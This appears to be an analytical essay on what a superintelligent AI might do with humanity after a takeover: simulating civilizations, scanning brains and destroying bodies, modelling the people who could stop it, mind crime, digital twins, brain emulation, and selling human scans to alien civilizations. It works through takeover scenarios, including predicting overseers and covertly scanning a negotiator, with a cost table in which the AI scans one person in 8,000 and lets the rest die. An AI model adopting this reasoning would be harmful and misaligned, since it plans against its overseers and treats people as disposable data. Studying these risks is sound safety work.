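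An AI that wants to know how often evolution produces intelligence has only one example, humanity. Anyone who asks this question must live somewhere intelligence evolved, so human existence is weak evidence of how often it evolves on other planets. To get a larger sample, the AI could simulate many planets and count how many produce a civilization, which Turchin and colleagues call a Fermi simulation. They use the term "singularity simulation" for a run that replays the arrival of the first self-improving AI under different starting conditions. Such runs would help an AI estimate what kinds of AI other civilizations build, and it could also use them to test whether new versions of itself are safe.

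Their rough estimates of the number of runs needed vary enormously by purpose. They suggest ten to several thousand runs for testing an AI in a virtual world, and perhaps only a few for generating training data. They suggest trillions for singularity simulations, but only because a benevolent AI might run that many to make hostile AIs doubt whether they are in the real world. This deterrence depends on the number of copies, while a researcher can stop once the answer is clear enough. The trillions figure is therefore little evidence of how many runs an AI would want for information alone.

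Human researchers may start running large social simulations well before any takeover. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) lists Fermi's paradox among the questions these simulations could help with, and warns against assuming that superintelligence will make them obsolete before they become available. Saad gives a better than 90% chance that, barring catastrophe or strict regulation, people will run thousands of them within a century for research, entertainment or business. Each would model at least tens of thousands of minds, though Saad expects most to contain no conscious minds. If conscious simulations also become feasible, Saad gives about a 15% chance that AIs take control and choose not to run them on a large scale. Saad doesn't say how likely a loss of control is, so we can't infer from this estimate what a typical AI would do after a takeover.

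### How detailed the runs would have to be

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, gives one reason to expect detailed simulations and another to expect crude ones. The first relies on Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which says that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to work through every step. Brains and ecosystems may be like this. If so, Tomasik argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, an AI might have to simulate them in large numbers and in fine detail.

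But an exact simulation seems to need more matter and energy than the thing it simulates. Tomasik gives the example of protein folding, which supercomputers simulate far more slowly than it happens, even though they contain vastly more atoms than the protein. He expects a superintelligence to do much better, but doubts that it could simulate a planet exactly on a computer smaller than that planet. If he is right, an AI that turned billions of planets into computers could simulate at most billions of worlds at once, even if it left out their suns and the cosmic rays that strike them.

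The AI would therefore have to simplify its simulation. Tomasik suggests that it could simulate most of a planet in broad outline and concentrate its computing power on the parts that matter most, such as the cells of living things. It might still have to simulate a brain neuron by neuron because of irreducibility, but it wouldn't have to simulate every atom in the rocks. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe at normal speed might take more than 10⁸⁰ operations a second, compared with at most 10²⁰ for one human mind.

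Crude runs could give wrong answers if history depends on tiny events. A slight change in the weather might determine which animals survive a drought, and so whether intelligence evolves. Tomasik replies that a planet's long-term course may depend mostly on large factors such as climate, geography and resources. Even if it doesn't, simplified runs might still give roughly the right mix of outcomes. This second reply is better because the AI wants to know how many planets produce civilizations and doesn't need to predict what happens on any particular one. Climate scientists can likewise estimate how often a region will have droughts without forecasting the rain on a given day.

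The AI could also do some of this research without simulations. Tomasik expects that a superintelligence might study the origin of life as human chemists do, by reproducing the temperature, moisture and chemistry of various planets in a laboratory and seeing whether life appears. If the Great Filter turned out to be the origin of life, the AI would learn this from these experiments rather than from rerunning human history, because human data help only with the later steps, from intelligent animals to the AIs they build.

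### How many runs and how many people

An AI would learn far more from early simulations than from later ones. If 1% of simulated planets produce a civilization, the AI would know this figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point after simulating 10,000 planets. Making the estimate ten times as precise would take a hundred times as many simulations, and the added precision would probably not change any of the AI's plans.

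Very rare events need more runs. If only one planet in a billion produces a civilization that builds an AI, the AI would almost certainly see none in 10,000 runs, and it would need about 33 billion runs to find 33. It could avoid most of that work by simulating each stage separately. Suppose the three hard stages are the origin of life, the evolution of intelligence, and the survival of a technological civilization until it builds an AI, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. With 100,000 runs of each stage, the AI would see about 100 successes per stage and could multiply the three success rates together. Its estimate from these 300,000 runs would be about as precise as one from 33 billion complete runs. This works only if the AI knows what the stages are and can start each run from a realistic state.

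Even so, a modest number of runs could include a great many people. If the last stage started from worlds like today's Earth and the AI simulated all eight billion inhabitants each time, 100,000 runs would include 800 trillion people. Turchin and colleagues think the AI would need to model in detail only those who could affect the outcome. They estimate that around 1,000 people work to prevent global catastrophes, and suggest that everyone else could be like background characters in a video game. The same runs would then include only 100 million detailed minds. These figures don't settle whether any of the simulated people would be conscious.

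Even with diminishing returns, an AI with enormous resources might do a great deal of research on humans. Turchin calculates that a millionth of a galaxy's energy is the output of 100,000 stars. An AI that used only that much for further research on humans would still have enough computing power to rerun human history an immense number of times.

Each additional person scanned also adds less value, because people share most of their biology and many remember the same events. Suppose the AI that expects human brain data to be worth one galaxy on average could get 90% of that value from a well-chosen million people. If the delay shrinks in proportion to the number of people, scanning a million would take about five minutes, instead of a month for everyone.

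| What the AI does | Expected gain, in galaxies | Loss from delay, in galaxies | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys everyone without scanning them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scans a million people | 0.9 | 0.00003 | about 0.9 |
| Scans everyone | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Spares Earth, with a year's delay | 1, or slightly more | 3 | about −2 |

In this example, the AI does best if it scans one person in 8,000 and lets the rest die. Scanning the other 7,999 would add only a tenth of the value but nearly all of the delay. The AI might start with the people who built it, because they know most about the event it wants to understand. Turchin's argument still supports preserving a good sample of humanity, but it gives most individuals little protection.

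The sample could be smaller still if the AI needs only enough material to grow new humans. Tomasik mentions in passing that an AI might save samples and specimens before destroying life on Earth. Frozen embryos would let it raise as many experimental subjects as it wanted, though none would remember the world before the takeover.

### Studying other minds instead

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that, for almost any set of values, the minds a superintelligence would find most interesting would not be human, since it could build other minds to study. Newly designed AIs could be far more varied than the human population and use much less energy. An AI preparing to meet alien machines might also learn more from studying machines than people.

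*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the same supplement, applies this reasoning to a plan by xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk. The company hoped that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep humans around because humans produce truths and are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even if an AI wanted the kind of truths humans produce, the people alive now would not be the way to get the most of them. Just as farmers bred hens to lay more eggs, an AI that needed human subjects could breed or engineer people who suited its experiments better, and house them with as few resources as possible.

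However, designed minds are limited as evidence about aliens because they show what the AI can build, and it wants to know what evolution produces without a designer. Humans are its only intelligent example of that. They are also the only check on its simulations. If simulations that start from the conditions of early Earth never produce anything like human history, the AI has reason to distrust what they show about other planets, and running more of them would not correct the model's errors.

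The best informational reason to keep something of humanity is that the AI could check its simulations against the original case, which engineering could not replace. But it would be checking them against events before the takeover, so it would need only an accurate record of those events, including brain scans if ordinary documents leave too much out. It could keep that record without keeping humans alive.

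### When the research would end

Simulation runs would probably be short because a researcher stops an experiment once it has given its result. Turchin and colleagues expect most simulations of our period to end soon after the simulated people build a superintelligent AI or destroy themselves, which they think would give people in our position hundreds of years or less. They also cite Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) for the point that a simulated civilization may start simulations of its own, which multiplies the computation needed until whoever runs the original has a strong reason to shut it down.

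The research programme as a whole might last much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and an entire galaxy trying every plausible recipe, until the expected improvement from trying another is almost zero. It then makes the best one until the end of time and never experiments again. An AI studying civilizations could stop in the same way, although it would have reason to resume if it met aliens who didn't fit its predictions.

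A million years is long enough for a great many human lives, but it is short compared with the future of an AI that might last for billions of years. Turchin's own reason for delaying irreversible acts also ends once the AI has a complete model of the universe. After that, no discovery could reveal a new use for humans, so there would be no value in keeping the option to use them. The AI might still keep the files, if only because deleting them would free up so little space.

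A living population would be a poor substitute for stored brain scans even while the research continued. People who had spent a century under an AI's control would no longer show how a civilization behaves when left alone, and they would become less informative the longer they lived that way. The AI could restart an emulation from the same scan each time and change one condition, which it couldn't do with a living person.

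An AI that valued humans only for information would have the most reason to keep them early on, when it might not yet know how much detail a scan must record. It could sensibly keep some people alive, or at least keep their brains frozen, until it had run a few scans and compared the results with the originals. Those people would gain some extra years, and perhaps decent care if stress would distort the comparison. Once the scans worked, the AI's interest in information would give it almost no reason to keep the originals.

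## Modelling its creators and whether the models would be minds

An AI that studies humanity in general can work from a sample of brains, and it matters little whose. But some of its decisions would depend on what a particular person will do. An AI planning a takeover might need to know whether a certain general would bomb its data centres, and facts about the average general would only partly help. It could build a predictive model from records of the general's behaviour, or scan his brain and run an emulation. An emulation might be a conscious person, so the choice of method could determine whether the AI creates and then deletes minds to make its forecasts.

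### Whom the AI would want to predict

Before and during a takeover, the AI would mostly want to predict people who could stop it, such as engineers who monitor it, executives who can switch it off and officials who command armies. One wrong forecast could ruin its plans. But it would need these forecasts only until no human could threaten it, which might take weeks or years. It would also have less computing power in this period than later, and little chance of scanning an opponent's brain.

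After a takeover, the AI might study its makers to find out how they shaped its goals. Training gives an AI its goals indirectly, so it may not know how they apply to cases its makers never considered, or whether someone left a hidden trigger in it. Most of the evidence would be in code, training data and company messages. Modelling the makers would help only to infer intentions that nobody wrote down. The AI would need to model a few thousand people at most, and it could stop once it understood its design.

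An AI that suspects it is inside a simulation might also try to infer what the operators want from it. If the operators descend from humans, human minds are the best available evidence of what they want. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a reference page on AI safety, lists models of civilizations that might be simulating the AI separately from models of the humans around it, because either could contain conscious minds. The AI may never be able to rule out that it is in a simulation, so it could have a reason to model its operators for as long as it exists. However, it would want to know the range of values that humanity's descendants might hold, and no single person's choices would matter much. It could also do this modelling once and keep the results, so lasting doubt doesn't imply that it would keep modelling people forever.

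### Mind crime

Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for harm done to conscious minds inside an AI's own computations. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) describes one of his examples, in which an AI creates simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, puts them in various situations to study human psychology and sociology, and then destroys them, all without anyone outside the AI seeing it.

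A rough model of a general might be conscious even if its memories and choices differed from his, and it would then be a new person. There could also be more models than humans. An AI might run a thousand versions of the general to compare a thousand possible threats against him.

Whether deleting a model is a death depends partly on what is lost. Suppose the AI starts an emulation from a stored scan, runs it for ten minutes, and deletes it but keeps the scan. On one view, the person has lost ten minutes of memory, as patients do under some sedatives. On another, a separate person lived for ten minutes and died. The comparison with memory loss gets weaker the longer the emulation runs, because after twenty years the copy has a life that the scan doesn't contain. The comparison doesn't apply to a rough model built without a scan, since deleting that model leaves nothing to restart it from.

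The scale of the problem therefore depends on whether accurate prediction requires so much detail. A predictive model copies what a person does, while an emulation copies the brain processes that produce it. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

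Many possible models of a person fall between a program that imitates his diary and a copy of every neuron. A table of a general's past decisions contains no mind. A program that represents his fear of disgrace and his memory of a failed operation, and works through his reasoning step by step, reproduces more of what makes him a person, even without neurons. A more efficient program might calculate with probabilities, such as a 30% chance that he is cautious, instead of simulating one definite man. Nobody knows how much of this structure is enough for consciousness, so an AI could commit mind crime without emulating anyone's brain. It has less reason to build detailed models if crude ones predict people well.

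### How well current AI predicts individuals

Researchers have tested crude prediction by making language models answer questions as particular people would, and they often call the results digital twins. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues made twins of over 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues point out in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

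A public dataset, Twin-2K-500, followed, with answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that the dataset's first twins reached 71.7% accuracy on withheld answers, about 87.7% of the human benchmark. This implies that people match their own earlier answers with only about 82% accuracy. To do much better than that, a model would have to track changes in mood, circumstances and attention. The twins also reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

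Peng and colleagues then gave the twins a harder test. They invited people from the dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on topics from political donations to hiring algorithms, and had each person's twin answer the same questions. They compared 164 outcomes by accuracy and correlation. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's on the answer scale, so a twin that picks 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 when the person picked 5 scores 0.833. Correlation measures whether people with higher answers tended to have twins with higher answers.

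| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, without a language model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age and income | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A language model with no information about the person achieved 88% of the full twins' improvement over random answers. Adding hundreds of the person's answers didn't significantly raise accuracy above what demographics alone provided. It improved the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

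The two measures matter for different decisions. Suppose two officials rate their willingness to compromise at 2 and 4 out of 7, and their twins answer 3 and 5. An AI choosing which official to approach would correctly identify the more willing one, because the twins' answers are in the right order. An AI working out how much to offer either official would overestimate that official's willingness by a point.

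The twins' errors also followed patterns. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the generic model's answers than to those of the people they were copying. The twins had better factual knowledge and made more rational choices than those people. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a famous experiment that their training data probably described, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. This is a serious weakness for forecasting a takeover, when people would be frightened, badly informed and in an unprecedented situation.

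*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires. Most people score near the middle of a personality scale, so a model that always guesses the middle has a low average error even though it can't tell one person from another. The study tested models on people with unusually high or low scores, gave some models a person's true personality profile, and varied how much of the person's writing they received. In many configurations, the predictions stayed close to what would be expected of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

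Training a model on human behaviour may work better than telling a chatbot whom to imitate. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published such a model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) recounts. Centaur predicts the behaviour of people who were not in its training data, and behaviour in new experiments, better than earlier models did. But predicting how participants behave in an experiment is easier than predicting one named person across a lifetime of situations. The twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur did worse than the twins built on GPT-4.1, possibly because of Centaur's older base model or the format of the questions.

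*Synthetic Personalities* also describes a finding from Psych-201, a successor to Centaur's dataset. The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it behave less like a human, and instructing the assistant to play a particular person doesn't improve predictions of individuals. This may be why Peng and colleagues still had the problem when they tried newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

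These studies are a better guide to today's methods than to the limits of prediction. A superintelligence could train a model specifically for prediction, using years of someone's messages, purchases and phone calls instead of a questionnaire. The results still suggest that average human behaviour is much easier to predict than the differences between individuals. It is unclear whether better records would make those differences predictable, or whether some can be found only by examining the brain.

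### How close anyone is to emulating a brain

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, knowledge of how its cells behave, and a computer that can run the resulting model. Progress on all three has been much faster for small animals.

| Animal | Best map of the wiring | Most relevant model |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete, with 302 neurons | Imperfect, and limited to a few behaviours |
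| Fruit fly | Complete, including the nerve cord | About 140,000 simplified neurons steering a virtual body |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | The whole cortex, with almost 10 million neurons |
| Human | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 16,000 neurons | A cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, running 600 times too slowly |

In March 2026, a video from the startup Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding under the control of a simulated brain. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that virtual sugar or dust activates sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain, and activity spreads through roughly 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the software reads a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".

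Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the virtual body produced most of the behaviour, using controllers that other researchers had already trained to walk and groom. A three-line script that triggered grooming on contact with dust, feeding on contact with sugar and walking otherwise would have produced much the same video. In its own explanation, the company acknowledges that the model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and that the team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand.

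One missing part was the nerve cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn the brain's commands into leg movements. A team including the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia has now mapped every neuron in the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts the total at 166,000. Modellers could use the map to simulate the whole route from the senses to the muscles, but they would still be missing the hormones.

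Simulations of mammals are larger but rest on less data. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, with 26 billion connections across 86 regions. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows it in a resting state. The simulation calculates electrical activity separately for many compartments of each neuron, which is far more biological detail than Eon's fly has. But nobody has mapped more than a small fraction of a mouse's cortex at this scale, so the modellers had to infer most of the wiring. The result resembles mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse. An AI that wanted to predict a particular person would need the wiring of that person's brain.

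There is even less data on the human brain. The mapped cubic millimetre is about a millionth of a brain, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Stanford University has announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes it as an AI model that the team will train on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours each. The scanners can't pick out single neurons. Despite its name, the twin would be a model that predicts brain activity, and outside scientists question how useful or feasible the project is.

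Even a complete wiring map wouldn't be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and that nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The closest attempts recorded about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the nervous system in roundworms.

A commenter on the critique of Eon argues that a rough copy might still work surprisingly well, because larger brains depend more on overall wiring and less on the details of single neurons. Another replies that brains tolerate scattered random errors much better than one systematic error. A minute dose of LSD changes how an entire mind works, and an emulation missing one important chemical signal might go just as badly wrong. The second argument is better where prediction is concerned, because an emulation that is slightly off in every neuron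 could still think and talk, and perhaps be conscious, but make different choices from the original.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed emulations of humans may be decades away, if they are possible at all, but that AI could speed up the research. They illustrate what the first attempts might be like with a fictional emulation, Emma, who starts as an average of thousands of people's scans. Her makers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years, and for part of that time her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. If real development went this way, an AI might commit most of its mind crime before it had an emulation good enough to predict anyone.

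### A negotiator predicted in two ways

Suppose an AI is bargaining with a government negotiator during a takeover for a power station worth 100 units to it. A generous offer would use up 40 units and leave the AI with a gain of 60, and she would certainly accept it. A stingy offer would use up only 10 and leave a gain of 90, but if she refused it, the AI would get nothing.

A statistical model based on her emails and past deals gives a 60% chance that she would accept the stingy offer. That offer is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 units on average, so the AI makes the generous one and gains 60. If an emulation could reveal her answer in advance, the AI would make the stingy offer whenever she would accept it and the generous one otherwise, for an average gain of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 units. The emulation would therefore be worth up to 18 units.

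An emulation that predicted her answer correctly only 80% of the time, whichever answer she was going to give, would raise the average gain to 69.6 units, so it would be worth 9.6 units. It could be wrong because the scan missed something in her brain, or because the AI didn't know that her minister had phoned that morning.

The emulation's value also depends on how uncertain the AI is after using the statistical model. A perfect emulation is worth the most, 20 units, when the predicted chance that she accepts the stingy offer is two-thirds, because the two offers are then equally good. It is worth only 3 units when the predicted chance is 10% or 95%. As predictive models improve, more of their forecasts will be close to 0% or 100%, so an emulation will add less.

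Getting the scan is the harder problem, because current methods need a dead brain and the AI needs the negotiator alive to bargain with her. It could instead build a general human emulation and adjust it until its behaviour matched her emails and past deals. But many different brains could have produced the same records, so this emulation would share much of the statistical model's uncertainty. To do better, the AI would need to scan her while she was alive, presumably without her noticing.

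The emulation is worth the extra resources if the stakes are high, the two offers are nearly equal in value, her records contain nothing like the present situation, and the AI already has her scan. Opponents in a takeover meet the first three conditions more often than the last. After the takeover, the AI could scan its makers whenever it liked, but their choices would no longer threaten it. Emulating them would take a trivial share of its computing power, so even a slight gain in understanding might justify it. The risk of mind crime from emulations may therefore be greatest once the AI no longer urgently needs to predict anyone.

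### Whether the models would be conscious

Suppose the AI obtains the negotiator's scan and runs a thousand emulations of her, trying a different wording of its offer on each and deleting each one after it answers. Philosophers disagree about whether a thousand people would have lived and died. The table shows what three positions imply about each way of predicting her.

| View of consciousness | Statistical model | Emulation on ordinary chips | Emulation on hardware built like a brain |
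|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on how a system works | Probably not conscious, unless it reproduces enough of her thinking | Conscious, if faithful enough | Conscious, if faithful enough |
| It depends on what a system is physically | Not conscious on ordinary chips | Not conscious | Possibly conscious |
| A copy could work the same way without any experience | Its workings can't settle it | Its workings can't settle it | Its workings can't settle it |

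In a well-known argument for the first view, a surgeon replaces the negotiator's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The negotiator behaves normally throughout and insists that nothing has changed. If her experience had faded, she would be completely wrong about her own mind even though it was still working properly. Defenders of the argument find that hard to believe, so they conclude that she is still conscious after the last neuron is replaced, and that an emulation would be conscious too. Saad accepts part of this reasoning. He says that close functional similarity to the brain processes behind consciousness would be a reason to think an emulation is conscious, but he finds it unclear whether the designs of current AI systems could support consciousness.

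This view leaves open how faithful a copy has to be to have experiences. If experience depends on the details of how neurons fire, the only copies that have it are emulations. If it depends on broader patterns of attention, memory and feeling, a good enough statistical model might reproduce those patterns without anyone intending it to.

People who think consciousness depends on physical makeup often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. In the same way, a computer might describe every neuron in a brain without having any experience. On some versions of this view, what matters is how the machine's parts physically affect one another, so the same program could be conscious on one computer and not on another. An indifferent AI would choose its hardware for speed and energy use, and if these versions are right, that choice would determine by accident whether the thousand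 negotiators felt anything. One reply is that some things do survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds, but it is unclear whether experience is one of them.

On the third view, a perfect working copy without any experience is at least conceivable. Someone who holds this view can still think that emulations would have experiences, because in our universe experience always accompanies the right kind of processing. But if nothing guarantees that connection, a model's level of detail couldn't prove either that it has experiences or that it lacks them.

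These positions affect whether emulation could count as keeping humans alive. If emulations on ordinary chips have no experiences, deleting them kills nobody, but an AI that replaced humanity with them would not have kept anyone alive. If they are conscious, a person might survive as an upload, and the AI might have killed someone each time it deleted an emulation after a single question. So anyone who hopes to survive a takeover as an upload also has reason to worry about mind crime.

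Asking the emulations whether they are conscious wouldn't settle the question. A faithful copy of the negotiator would say yes because the original would, whether or not the copy had any experiences. A language model trained on her diary would probably say yes too.

Saad gives about a 60% chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible within a century if technological progress continues. If they do, he gives about a 40% chance that someone will run them on a large scale without believing that the minds are conscious. Together these imply about a 24% chance that someone will simulate conscious minds on a large scale by accident, though Saad is thinking mainly of simulations run by people.

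Some philosophers think this uncertainty is a reason for care. *The Interests of Digital Minds* illustrates the point with two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and then hear what might be knocking from inside. One isn't sure it was a person, and the other treats that doubt as enough reason to start fumigating. Bradley and Saad propose that an AI system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that its interests matter in their own right. A careful human laboratory could follow that rule by refusing to run detailed models of people until it knew more. An indifferent AI would have no reason to follow it, and would run whichever model gave the most useful prediction for the resources it used.

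## Trade with civilizations the AI might meet

An AI with no further use for human minds might still keep scans of them to sell to another civilization, probably from a distant galaxy, that it met as it spread through space. A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay asked where his belief in a small motive to spare people came from, and he guessed that it was 60% trade and 40% AIs caring slightly about people. The 60% also includes a different kind of trade, with parties that the AI never contacts.

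### From scan to sale

During or soon after the takeover, the AI would preserve and scan people's brains, either before killing them or in the process. It would store the scans, which takes almost no matter, and use the bodies for something else. As its probes spread from galaxy to galaxy, each new base would receive a copy, because a file sent from Earth on request might take hundreds of millions of years to arrive. Eventually the probes would meet machines from another civilization. The two sides would have to agree on a border, and the AI could offer the scans in return for something it wanted. For example, an AI that makes paperclips might ask for a few galaxies on the other side of the border.

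The AI doesn't have to care about people at any stage, as long as it is patient and thinks a buyer is likely enough.

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that this could happen. He doesn't rule out a small human future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid turned into a computer, or around a star of its own. But he thinks every plausible route to such a future involves what he would clearly count as death, with everyone's bodies burned. He also thinks the difference between a zoo and oblivion is small compared with the loss of the chance to fill the universe with good things.

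One commenter replied that an alien zoo is much the same as an AI taking the rest of the universe and leaving people alone, which is the outcome Soares argues against. Being sold is very different from being left alone, though, because the people sold die, or at least stop living, and may start again in the very distant future. A sale could make extinction less permanent, but the takeover would be just as deadly for the people alive at the time.

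### What a buyer could want

A commenter asked Soares why aliens would want a human zoo if the AI doesn't, then suggested that there may be many alien civilizations, so a few could care about humans even if the average one doesn't. Greenblatt similarly argues that a tiny fraction of civilizations would be enough if they spent a significant share of their resources on preserving humans. He thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about such things, because other species may have handled their own AIs more competently. But if most species lose control of their AIs, the typical civilization the AI meets would be another indifferent AI, which would trade for humans only if they were useful to it.

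A compassionate buyer would want the dead to live again, so it would offer the most for a complete and accurate set of scans. The people scanned would probably wake up somewhere pleasant, though they might not get to choose where. One of Greenblatt's commenters expects such a buyer to provide a nice zoo that also serves the buyer's other purposes, and suspects that aliens would respect human choices about as much as people respect the choices of trees.

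A buyer interested in science could make do with a sample of human minds. Like an AI doing its own research, it would prefer unaltered scans to living captives. It might run the scans in experiments or display them, and it would look after the people in them only as well as its research required.

Other buyers might want evidence of how the AI treats weaker parties. Two civilizations that share a border for billions of years each have reason to wonder what the other would do if it became the stronger one. To reassure such a neighbour, the AI would need to have kept people alive and reasonably free since the takeover, since scanning their minds while killing them would be evidence that it treats weaker parties badly.

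An AI could fake this kind of evidence by creating a contented human colony shortly before the meeting. It couldn't alter light that had already left the solar system, so a neighbour with a large enough telescope might still see whether Earth had kept its sunlight. Even a genuine record of sparing humans would be better evidence of foresight than of kindness, though foresight may be all a neighbour wants in a trading partner. The AI might also overrun many other weak civilizations as it expands, and its treatment of them would be more recent evidence than its treatment of humans.

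Finally, a buyer that doesn't care about humans might want scans of them as leverage over someone who does. It would need scans that could still be run, and it might gain by mistreating the scanned people.

The AI would have to choose what to keep before any of these buyers could state their terms. The commenter who compared humans to trees argues that this favours scans. Scans would appeal to both "Very Specific Altruists" and "Weird Curious Zookeepers", and having both kinds of bidder would raise the price. The AI could later rebuild a solar system for anyone who wanted one, so it would lose only the buyers who insisted on the uninterrupted original. Greenblatt replies that keeping people physically alive as well would take few extra resources, so the AI could serve those buyers too.

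### How far away the buyers are

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when expanding civilizations would meet. It assumes that evolution has to complete several "hard steps", each so unlikely that most planets never complete it. With six steps, a planet's chance of having completed them all grows with the sixth power of time, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future, which makes humanity look strangely early.

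Their explanation is that species like ours can arise only in space that "grabby" civilizations haven't yet reached, and that these civilizations will soon fill the universe. Grabby civilizations expand fast, visibly change the regions they control, and never give them up. The model applies whether the expanding party is a species or a machine, so an AI that took over Earth and spread outward would count as grabby.

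The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilizations arise by assuming that humanity appeared at about the time such civilizations typically start. They infer from the absence of visible grabby civilizations that the third parameter, the speed of expansion, is more than half the speed of light. Slow expanders would have left large altered patches in the sky, whereas the light from fast ones arrives only shortly before they do.

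On these assumptions, about one galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilization. At the density of galaxies Hanson and colleagues use, neighbouring civilizations would start roughly 800 million light years apart. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, likewise gives distances of around a billion light years, based on earlier work by the physicist S. Jay Olson. The table shows how long Earth's descendants would wait to meet a neighbour in two versions of the Hanson model.

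| Expansion speed and hard steps | Shortest 1% of waits | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half lightspeed, 6 steps | under 19 million years | 490 million years | 2.2 billion years |
| Three-quarters lightspeed, 12 steps | under 6 million years | 190 million years | 880 million years |

Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) gives the wait as roughly a billion years.

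Later work makes these figures look less secure. Cook (2022), in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, shows that the odds of meeting other civilizations depend on how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers like us exist, Cook is almost certain that Earth's future reach includes many grabby civilizations. Under the self-sampling assumption, which favours theories on which we are typical observers, Cook is about 85% confident that it includes none. But even under that assumption, anyone certain that planets around stars longer-lived than the Sun can support advanced life should conclude that there most likely are some within reach. The median wait before a grabby civilization is visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years in one of Cook's example universes, where they are common, and 20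 billion years in another, where they are rare.

The hard steps are also in dispute. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Mills and colleagues forcefully challenged them in 2025, and builds a simpler model without them. If intelligence doesn't require a series of very unlikely steps, humanity may not be early, and its timing wouldn't need a deadline to explain it. Kipping asks how rare expanders must be for the universe not to have filled up already. If they started spreading 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang at a tenth of lightspeed, one expander per million galaxies would have filled half the universe by now. At close to lightspeed, one per billion galaxies would have been enough.

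At Kipping's density of galaxies, those rates put starting points about 1.5 billion and 15 billion light years apart. Hanson and colleagues expect far more neighbours than the fast case allows, because in their model hard steps crowd the starting dates together, so no civilization gets far before meeting another. Without that crowding, the first few civilizations take most of the space.

Kipping also works out which rate of expanders arising in each galaxy, λ, the self-indication assumption favours. The filled fraction of the universe is 1 − e^(−kλ), where k depends on the expanders' speed and head start. If observers like us arise in proportion to λ, but only in the unfilled part, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This is highest when kλ = 1, at which point 63% of the universe is already full. On that reasoning the AI would have neighbours, though perhaps very distant ones.

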